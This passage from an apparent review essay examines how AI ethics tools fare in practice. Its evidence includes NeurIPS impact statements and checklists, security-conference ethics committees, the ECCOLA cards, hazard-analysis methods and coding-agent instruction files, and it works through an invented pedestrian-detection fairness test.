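Many evaluators tried to make their tests realistic, but only in some respects. They often used public datasets, such as one from the 1994 US census, and asked participants to work alone. In one study, the researchers told each participant that they were the decision-maker for their team, then gave them a colleague's analysis to review. Many engineers describe somebody else making the decision as an obstacle, and this setup removed it.

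Berman and colleagues stopped searching in December 2022, so their review leaves out the later Farsight experiment. It also leaves out tests that companies kept private, but a company choosing a tool can't see those either.

### Why a usable tool can leave the product unchanged

Suppose a data scientist at a bank tries a fairness library. It runs in her usual software, uses terms she knows and takes an hour, so she would call it both relatable and usable. It shows that the bank's lending model rejects more good applicants from one group than from another. For the model to change, she has to interpret the result correctly, her team has to find time to look for a remedy, and a manager has to accept consequences such as a later launch or fewer profitable loans. A usability test normally ends after the first of these steps, and even that step can fail. In one evaluation that Berman and colleagues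 reviewed, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what a model had done from the tool alone.

The way people judge ethics tools also conflicts with the tools' purpose. Developers make these tools because they think the usual way of building AI is not good enough, but evaluators check how well the tools fit into it. The makers of one tool wanted people to be able to use it while writing "little or no code". A tool meant to make a team stop and consult the people its product affects would score badly if judged on how well it fits into the team's usual work. If its developers kept revising it to improve that score, they might remove the interruption it was meant to create.

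Usability still matters, since a tool that nobody can operate has no effect either. One publication in the review compares an automated tool with an interactive one and notes that automation saves users time but may leave them understanding less, because they explore less.

### What NeurIPS authors wrote when they had to

Requirements produce especially useful records because even people who would never open a toolkit have to respond. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering good and bad consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

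Under the rule, by their count, 90% of papers had a real statement and the other 10% effectively opted out. Statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

There is less evidence that authors gave the statement much thought. A survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year, found that the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement and just under half spent less than one. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) quotes the survey's finding that authors felt "nonchalance" towards the statement and saw it as a "burden". Still, 16% had asked others for help, and some of those who supported the rule said the thinking was the most valuable part. An hour is very little compared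 with the months that go into a paper, but many of these authors might otherwise have spent no time on the broader impact of their research.

The average statement also used synonyms for "positive" more often (4.6 times) than synonyms for "negative" (3.6 times). A fifth of the papers contained no synonym for "negative". Even if that fifth includes every paper that opted out, about one paper in ten had a real statement with no such word. Ashurst and colleagues call the word counts a crude proxy, since an author can describe a harm without using a listed word.

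The differences between subject areas are more useful for comparing the two explanations.

| Main subject of the paper | Papers that opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

All these authors faced the same rule and deadline, yet theorists opted out more than ten times as often as people who worked on applications (roughly 49 of 195 papers against 6 of 283). The foreignness account predicts this difference, which is too large to be due to chance. But the organisers had told people submitting very theoretical work that they could write "not applicable". That may also be the correct answer for some proofs, in which case opting out doesn't show that the author found ethics foreign.

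The incentives account can explain why so many statements were short. Reviewers could refer a paper to a team of ethics experts, but the statement did not have to meet any standard of quality, so an author who wrote three careful pages gained little over one who wrote three sentences. By contrast, *Putting AI ethics to work* explains that US law requires citizens to have a part in environmental impact statements, so a developer has to expect readers who may object.

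### Checklists and blank boxes

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. The conference's organisers said authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Some of the new questions were much more concrete. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) quotes one about the estimated hourly wage of research participants. An author can answer that question without a theory of justice, and a reader can judge whether the wage was fair.

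The question about society stayed vague. The conference's later instructions, which *FormCoach* (2025) reproduces, ask for one or two sentences to justify each answer and warn that organisers will reject any paper without a checklist. Two papers show how little the answer itself reveals, though the "no" from one is more informative than the "yes" from the other. Each had to state whether it discussed both positive and negative impacts. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answered yes, then explained that its mostly theoretical work raised no concerns. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answered no because it discussed only the benefits.

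*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed a much larger set of answers, 73,922 from 3,214 papers accepted in 2025 by EMNLP, a language processing conference whose checklist drew partly on the NeurIPS one. Authors mostly said they had done what the checklist asked about experiments, data and software, but 53% dismissed the question about the potential risks of their work.

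Some authors evidently answered without much care. In the main part of the conference, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained contradictions, such as stating that the paper involved no datasets or software and then that the authors had documented them. (The study's abstract gives a lower figure of 6%.) When authors answered "no" to a question that called for an explanation, 45% wrote nothing or at most ten words. Length is a rougher measure of care than contradiction, because a short explanation can be complete.

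Authors who answered "no" left the explanation blank 17.1% of the time for the question about risks and 3.1% of the time for a newer question about whether they had used AI assistants. Neither question is about the experiments, so the difference can't simply be that researchers ignore everything nontechnical. They may expect colleagues to care how they used AI. Incentives could also explain why technical questions got more "yes" answers, since reviewers judge papers largely on their experiments. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates.

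Developers also leave parts of voluntary forms blank. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and most often neglected those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Environmental impact and limitations could seem foreign to an engineer, but evaluating a model is ordinary engineering. All three sections take extra work and could make the model look worse, so incentives explain this pattern better than unfamiliarity does.

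### A field that runs its own ethics review

Computer security researchers, whose experiments can do direct harm, have gone further than most in reviewing one another's ethics. In a case known as "Hypocrite Commits", researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted vulnerable code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without asking its maintainers. A leading conference accepted the resulting paper in 2021. The next year, two of the field's four top conferences set up ethics committees, and a third has since followed. The first committee at one of them, USENIX Security, consisted of 15 experienced reviewers from the field.

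In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied how this happened by reading 99 calls for papers from the four conferences, counting papers that mentioned ethics and interviewing 20 researchers, half of them senior. The field had had its own ethical framework, the Menlo Report, since 2012, but none of the four conferences mentioned it in a call for papers until 2022. Coming from within the field was evidently not enough to spread the framework, and interviewees thought it was not very "actionable".

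Two senior interviewees said researchers could once take ethical questions about a paper to an advisory service, but it closed because few people were interested. USENIX Security later required an ethics section in every paper submitted to its 2025 conference, and allowed an extra page for it. In the first round, the organisers rejected more than 20% of submissions, mainly because the section was missing. Many authors had apparently not noticed the new rule, or had not expected anyone to enforce it.

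A penalty can make people write an ethics section, but interviewees gave differing accounts of whether writing one makes them think about ethics. More than half said ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had given ethics more thought for USENIX Security than for other conferences, and has since used that work as a starting point for new papers. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. A conference chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated the rule. Another interviewee compared it to strict password policies, which lead people to reuse weak passwords.

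The best argument for requiring everyone to use an ethics tool came from an interviewee who said that the worst ethical problems turn up in papers by people who "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Such people will not choose to use one, however well it suits them. If they have to, some will just paste in a paragraph, but others may discover that their experiment affects other people.

The interviews can't show how common either response is. People who care about ethics were probably more likely to agree to take part, and most researchers don't like admitting that they copied their ethics section. Hantke and colleagues also didn't test whether the research itself became less harmful. The conferences' reviews can't easily make it so, because a committee sees a study only after the researchers have finished it. The committee can ask questions or recommend rejection, but it can't undo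 an experiment on people who never agreed to it. The NeurIPS and EMNLP forms have the same weakness, although an author who expects to fill one in next year might plan differently now.

Most of the interviewees wanted outsiders to join the ethics review that their own colleagues already ran. When Hantke and colleagues proposed adding outside ethics experts to the committees, support averaged 4.6 out of 5, though this is probably somewhat high because people in the study were told to ignore whether the proposals were feasible. Some interviewees suggested philosophers, sociologists and lawyers. USENIX Security had already paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025, and two interviewees reported that this helped bridge the gap between the disciplines. This support for outside experts counts against the idea that technical researchers reject ethics because of who wrote it.

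## How to design a tool that practitioners treat as their own

Engineers already test their code, review one another's changes and pay security specialists to attack their systems, and they don't think of this tedious checking as an imposition. Several designers of ethics tools have tried to make ethics a similar habit. In *Ethical Toolkit*, a set of seven exercises for technology companies, Vallor wants ethical practice to be "seen as a natural part of the job of good engineering and design".

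One of the exercises, risk sweeping, is modeled on the attacks security specialists stage to test a system. The team meets at set points in a project, and everybody has to name ways the product could harm someone. Vallor points out that security teams don't consider a test wasted effort if it finds nothing. Security is a clever model because an ethics tool's successes are just as hard to see, and engineers already accept this about security tests.

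Vallor combines familiarity with rewards. In Vallor's example, a company that makes wearable health devices requires risk sweeps at four stages, from the first proposal to the period after release, and its managers record useful contributions in performance reviews. This combination is sensible for a company, but if the exercise worked, nobody could tell whether familiarity or the rewards had mattered. Because the company is imaginary, the example explains how the exercise should run but is no evidence that it succeeds.

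### An invented example: fairness as a test of pedestrian detection

Suppose a team builds the software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. The engineers agree with their company's principle that its products should treat people fairly, but they never use it. They decide to turn it into a test.

The team has test images of 12,000 pedestrians. The software misses 200 of the 10,000 adults (2%) and 100 of the 2,000 children (5%), or 2.5% of pedestrians overall. Under the team's release rule, no group's miss rate may be more than 1.5 times the overall rate, which here is 3.75%. The children's rate is above that limit, so the team can't release the software. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, because the 95% confidence interval for the children's rate, about 4.1% to 6.0%, is entirely above the limit.

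| What can make a tool foreign | The principle | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Fairness" | Miss rate for each group |
| Place in the workflow | A page on the company website | A check before every release |
| Ownership | The ethics committee | The engineers who build the detector |
| Aims | Treat people justly | Detect every group nearly as well as the average |

For the engineers, the aims change least, because they already wanted to detect pedestrians. They have added a rule that a detector can fail even if its average performance is good. The addition is modest, but it stopped the company from releasing software that would otherwise have gone out.

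The repair is also harder than it looks, because the limit falls with the overall miss rate. If the team cuts the number of missed children to 75, the miss rate for children falls to 3.75%, but the limit drops to about 3.4%. To pass, the software can miss no more than 66 children.

This is the sort of concrete step that participants in the 2025 autonomous driving pilot asked for. But the test can't determine whether the car should drive near schools at all. The miss rate could be the same on a quiet road and outside a school at the end of the day, though far more children would be in danger there. The test also doesn't cover whether their parents had any say, and somebody who cared about fairness might well have started with both questions.

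### Who writes the questions

The invented engineers wrote their own test, but most ethics tools come from somebody else. Pilots' checklists often did too. Aeroplane manufacturers designed them, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items they considered redundant and missed critical actions. After several crashes in the 1980s, researchers began to study how crews used checklists.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, cite this history as a reason to involve practitioners from the start. They worked with 48 people from 12 technology companies, first interviewing 14 of them while drafting a checklist with six to 14 items for each of six stages of development. Then 38 people took part in two rounds of workshops, where they stuck notes on the items they wanted to change and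 coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or difficult. In the second round, participants also criticised storyboards showing how a company might introduce the checklist.

Participants wanted the checklist to match their existing workflow, so the researchers arranged it by stage of development, whereas many earlier checklists were arranged by principle. They also identified "pause points", moments when a team already stops and could go through the checklist without scheduling another meeting.

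Most of the practitioners thought it would be difficult to ask the people affected by a system for their views, and several said the same about monitoring fairness after release. Madaio and colleagues kept both items in the checklist and added prompts to ask for outside views at every stage. They wrote the first and last drafts themselves, which probably helped keep the difficult items in. By contrast, the biologists who wrote their own rules at Asilomar kept the most controversial subjects off the agenda.

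Some participants feared that the checklist would set numerical targets. One said a target "becomes easy to game, without making things more fair". Under the invented release rule, for example, if the detector gets worse and misses 300 adults instead of 200, the overall miss rate rises to 3.33% and the limit rises to 5%, so the children's rate of 5% becomes acceptable. The software would pass for the same reason if the team added images of another 6,000 children to the test, with the same 5% miss rate. Neither change makes children safer, and a fixed ceiling on every group's miss rate would prevent both tricks.

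Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Checklist* that considering each group separately may hide harm to people who belong to more than one. If 40 of the 2,000 children use wheelchairs and the detector misses ten of them, it misses a quarter of the wheelchair users, but the software could still pass with 66 missed children in total.

The researchers therefore left numbers out of their checklist and ask teams to "define fairness criteria" themselves. This makes the checklist harder to game, but it also lets teams answer however they like. A numerical threshold can stop a release without anyone having to win an argument. Participants also wanted the power to stop a release. One asked how to give everybody a "big red button" without making the person who presses it a troublemaker. Another recalled that accessibility problems didn't hold up releases in the past but now "definitely"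 do.

This study supports the incentives account about as much as it supports the foreignness account. "I get paid to go fast," one participant said, and many thought a checklist would work only if senior managers made fairness a priority. Participants were also reacting to a draft. Madaio and colleagues planned to try the checklist with teams later, so they had no figures on adoption.

In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud. Three had already used it. Adapting the checklist was work in its own right, and employers rarely recognised it. One participant loved an item about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

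Participants mostly thought that product or project managers should adapt the checklist, but it was less clear who should decide whether a team had completed an item. "We don't have a clear owner of this," one said about creating the template. A team can therefore have a checklist in its own words without anyone being responsible for it.

The meetings about adapting the checklist seemed useful anyway. One participant's team discussed early on when a model should include race or gender, and could refer back to that discussion when the question returned. If this is typical, a company that buys a perfectly tailored checklist may miss some of the benefit of tailoring it themselves. But a team could also remove whatever it dislikes. One participant asked whether their team could skip stages that weren't relevant, and a team that finds ethics foreign may decide that many stages aren't relevant.

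### Fitting the tool into a working week

Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020), in *ECCOLA*, focused on the workflow. Their tool is a deck of 21 cards for agile development, in which teams work in short cycles called sprints. Each card has an explanation of why an issue matters, some questions and a practical example. The communication card, for instance, includes the question of whether users know they are dealing with an AI system. For each sprint, the team picks the cards it considers relevant and writes notes on them.

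The ECCOLA deck grew out of an unsuccessful trial of RESOLVEDD, a method from business ethics that the researchers made five teams of students use in 2018. It got the teams talking about ethics, but the students thought it unsuitable for their work and lost their commitment to it once it was no longer compulsory. This fits the foreignness account, which predicts that people will drop an unfamiliar tool as soon as they can. However, the paper does not follow the students who later used ECCOLA beyond the end of their course, so we can't tell whether their commitment lasted any longer.

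In 2019, 27 student teams tried three versions of the cards on ideas for autonomous ships. After the first week, the researchers cut academic jargon, added practical examples and removed the references to research, which no team reported using. Teams also said the method felt like one more process added to the others. They ignored the fixed sequence in the instructions and used individual cards when they seemed helpful, so the researchers sensibly dropped the sequence and redesigned the cards to work separately.

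The cards' designers also dropped a notation called Essence. It came from software engineering, and they had chosen it partly because developers could combine it with any method they already used. Although the students had been assigned a book about Essence, it made the cards more confusing because they had to learn the notation as well as the ethics. An idea can come from engineering and be unfamiliar to most engineers, so a designer has to find out what the intended users know.

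The students' notes showed that they had analysed ethical issues and changed some of their ideas, which is better evidence than a favourable questionnaire. But every team used the cards, so there was no comparison group. The later tests involved only two members of a real blockchain project, who used about six cards per cycle from a modified deck, and eight researchers at a conference. None of these tests involved a working AI development team.

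*A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) cites an initial validation in which the ECCOLA cards increased developers' and product managers' attention to ethics even when nobody enforced their use. *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) gives a more cautious but compatible account, noting that nobody had analysed the method beyond its own development and validation.

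In a later project, described in *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021), researchers working on a port terminal used ECCOLA to turn workshop notes into "ethical user stories". A user story is a short description of what somebody needs from the software. Teams routinely plan their work from such stories, so developers recognise the format. An ethical requirement written this way has the same form as any other item on the backlog, the list from which the city's developers took their work.

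A designer can also attach ethics to something people already have to do. Richmond Wong's *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* suggests designing tools that "piggyback" on processes a company already regards as legitimate. Its main example, drawn from earlier research, is the privacy impact assessment, which data protection laws often require. People who wanted to raise fairness issues at their companies used these assessments to do so.

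Adding ethics questions to an existing review gives them the review's authority as well as its familiarity, so it ought to help whichever of the two matters more for adoption. A participant in the 2024 checklist study wanted to "shoehorn related topics into the existing review processes" because colleagues were tired of reviews. The drawback, as Madaio and colleagues note, is that fairness can get lost among privacy concerns. A hiring program could keep every applicant's data secure and still favour one group.

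### Engineers' own methods for finding hazards

Safety engineers have spent decades working out how aircraft, power stations and medical devices might hurt people. If their methods could also cover social harms, nobody would need to persuade engineers to adopt a philosopher's framework. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) presented two of these methods to 30 practitioners at six companies.

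In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a team breaks a system into its functions and lists how each could fail, what would happen and why. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. In the paper's wording, a high detection score means that detection is likely, but that would rank the failures easiest to catch as the most urgent, so a high score presumably means that detection is difficult. The invented driving team might consider a child hidden behind a parked car and give scores of 10, 4 and 6, for a product of 240. The team deals with the failures with the highest products first.

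System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the people who have a stake in the system and what they could lose. The team diagrams who or what controls each part and what feedback they receive. It then looks for control actions that would be unsafe if taken, omitted or taken at the wrong time, and works out how each could happen. This addresses the question about schools more directly than the pedestrian test did. The diagram includes the dispatcher who sends cars past a school at the end of the school day, and that instruction could be unsafe even if every component worked as designed.

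Participants agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. They were less sure about the scoring, because it is hard to put a number on a possible social harm. One said of some serious concerns that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Multiplying the scores is also a problem, because a catastrophe scored 10, 2 and 2 comes to 40, the same as a nuisance scored 2, 4 and 5.

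The methods were also less familiar to AI companies than the phrase "engineers' own" suggests. Many participants knew of something like FMEA, but parts of STPA were unfamiliar. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person. As with Essence, aerospace engineers' familiarity with a method does little to make it familiar to people who build recommendation systems.

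These are first impressions, and most participants had not used the methods. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each one and ten discussing it. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers. The others were researchers, managers and advisers, all with experience of assessing social and ethical risks, so the study can't show whether engineers would treat hazard analysis as their own.

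A later case study, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), applied both methods to systems that generate images from text. It examined how training data is processed, how a model is integrated into a product, and how artists use it. The analysts found known hazards, such as sexual images of people who had not consented, and some they believed were new, such as the effect that filters for English words have on language. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports the STPA results in nearly the same words, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. The analysts called their work a proof of concept, but it suggests that a method made for physical accidents can find harms well outside the software itself.

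### Rules for coding agents

The newest place to put an ethics tool is the software that developers use to write code. Few such tools existed in the computational notebooks where data scientists often work. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) found 16 studies of notebook extensions among 146 papers. Most of the extensions that could be installed improved how notebooks display their contents. The review mentions one extension that warns about possible fairness problems in the code.

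AI coding agents have changed the situation, because developers now write down how they want the agent to behave. They keep these instructions in files that the agent reads as it works. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, collected 40,079 such files from 8,893 open-source projects. They used two language models to find passages that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. They found such passages in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. (Correcting for the models' estimated error rates would bring the first figure down to about 38%.)

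By most standards, these instructions are as native to the field as ethics can be. They are part of the project and take the form of concrete rules, such as asking a person for approval before acting. This may be because many were never meant to be about ethics. Gao and colleagues counted any instruction that corresponded to a principle, and they acknowledge that some simply reflect good software engineering.

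The principles had also narrowed. Transparency mostly meant that the agent should report honestly to developers and maintainers, with almost nothing about explaining the finished software to its users. Fairness meant accessibility and translation into other languages and regional formats. Both are useful, but neither would make a biased lending program less biased. The files rarely mentioned society or the environment.

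Developers may still care about the public. An instruction file is a natural place to tell an agent how to work with its colleagues, and developers may discuss their project's effect on the public elsewhere. But a designer who looked only at these files would end up with a rather narrow idea of ethics.

It is also unknown whether the agents obey the rules they are given. Gao and colleagues recommend that developers back up important rules with permission settings and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. For example, an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if it misreads the instruction not to.

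*What Should I Do?* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey of developers about using AI in their own work. It turns their answers into 29 guidelines grouped by kind of task, such as writing code or running infrastructure, and six that apply to everything. Many pair a use with a condition ("Use AI to ...; demand AI to ..."), and others specify where developers should limit or prohibit AI. Developers should recognise these guidelines because they supplied the content. But they answered as users of AI, and people affected by the software might make quite different demands.

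### What the field's own measures leave out

Fitting ethics to a field's methods can limit it to what the field already measures. The invented driving team had labeled images of children, so it could test whether its system failed to detect them. It had no comparable dataset of parents' objections, and nobody would have asked the engineers to collect one.

In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), the company practitioners interviewed mostly approached fairness through computation. Rismani and colleagues found that engineers preferred to solve ethical problems by adjusting the model, collecting new training data or adding filters, while ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred changes to the interface, company policies and education. Their participants also said that quantitative tests can't capture diffuse, long-term effects.

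Fairness toolkits usually measure how much a system's performance differs between groups. Earlier research that Madaio and colleagues cite found that some practitioners could not express fairness that way for many of their products, including chatbots and search engines. Such a toolkit would be little help with those products, however well it fit into the practitioners' software. An engineer with one may also be tempted to look for unfairness only in the products it can handle.

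Language is only partly to blame. A team leader in public health told the 2024 interviewers that the team would start fairness work at the beginning if it had enough time, resources and control. Seven participants said that practitioners often have no incentive for the critical discussion that checklists are meant to prompt. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) also say that organisational factors partly explain the gap between how designers intend fairness tools to work and how teams use them. A team under pressure will probably do the measurable part first and run out of time for the rest, whatever vocabulary the tool uses.

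Safety engineering has the same limit even when a team has time to do it properly. According to Rismani and colleagues, teams can't use FMEA or STPA to answer questions such as "is this a good technology for society?" Their example is software that classifies people by gender. Hazard analysis might make the software slightly safer, but it would not address the objection that nobody should automate this task.

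Wong sees this as a question of whose expertise a tool favours. A tool written in the language of engineering, design or law makes that field's approach look like the legitimate one, and "narrows the scope of what gets considered as legitimate ethical action". In the driving example, defining fairness as a miss rate makes the engineers who built the detector the experts. A crossing guard who has watched the traffic outside the school for ten years knows a good deal about the danger, but the test has no place for that knowledge. Wong accepts that designers of any tool have to make such a choice and asks only that they make it deliberately.

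I think the narrower tool is often worth having. The hypothetical test found a serious danger to children that the company's principle had not revealed, and the engineers could fix it themselves. What the tool leaves out becomes a serious problem when people treat the test as a measure of fairness as a whole, for example if the company advertises that its cars have passed a fairness test. Car companies could easily make this mistake, since their public reports already focus on collision avoidance and traffic rules.

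### Pairing an internal tool with outside review

Designers have several answers to this problem, most of which bring in people who don't share the team's assumptions. Vallor wants project managers to seek outside input on at least one risk sweep, perhaps from a focus group, people testing an early version, or critics of the technology. Vallor also allows that some risks are "no-go" and would mean abandoning the project.

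In another of Vallor's illustrations, a company is designing an app to help young autistic people in social settings. None of the designers is autistic. During the exercise, they consider whose interests they have assumed without checking, and realise that they don't know whether autistic people want the app. They invite young autism activists and care professionals to talk to them, and discover that some planned features might not help everyone. The team thus questions the product's basic aims in an ordinary design meeting, before it has much to lose by changing them.

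The weak point is that the company chooses whom to invite. Vallor suggests that outside critics could sign a non-disclosure agreement. This might persuade a nervous company to let them in, but it would also keep them from telling the public if the company ignored them.

The checklist by Madaio and colleagues also includes some outside scrutiny. It has teams prepare for complaints and third-party audits before launch. If they can't fix a fairness problem, they are supposed to consider abandoning development or, after release, shutting the system down. They only have to consider these options, but because the options are written down, a junior engineer can point to them.

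Formal standards can give insiders something similar. Wong notes that an AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists user experience specialists among the people who should take part at several stages. A designer left out of a meeting can cite that document. Rismani and colleagues note that when car and medical device makers took up safety engineering, regulation and company organisation also changed. Engineers in those industries, like doctors with medical ethics, may now regard hazard analysis as their own partly because outsiders once insisted on it.

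For the invented car, the engineers could reasonably keep the pedestrian test while the city's transport authority decides where the car may drive, after hearing from schools and parents. The authority might allow the car on main roads but keep it away from schools at the start and end of the school day. It would need the engineers' results to decide well, so the internal tool would help the outside review. The authority should also check some of the images itself, because the team could easily pass the test by changing the mix of images.

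An outside review of this kind does not have to feel like part of engineering. It needs access to the results and the power to refuse, which Google's proposed council on AI did not have. Even then, it can fail if the authority lacks the expertise to question the company or wants the investment too much to refuse it.

The engineers may also stop thinking because there is a reviewer, much as the city's project manager said that the steering group had its own ethical people. One way to discourage this is to require the team to send the authority, along with its miss rates, a list of the questions its test could not answer. The engineers would have to write down questions such as whether the car belongs outside a school, but they would not have to settle them.
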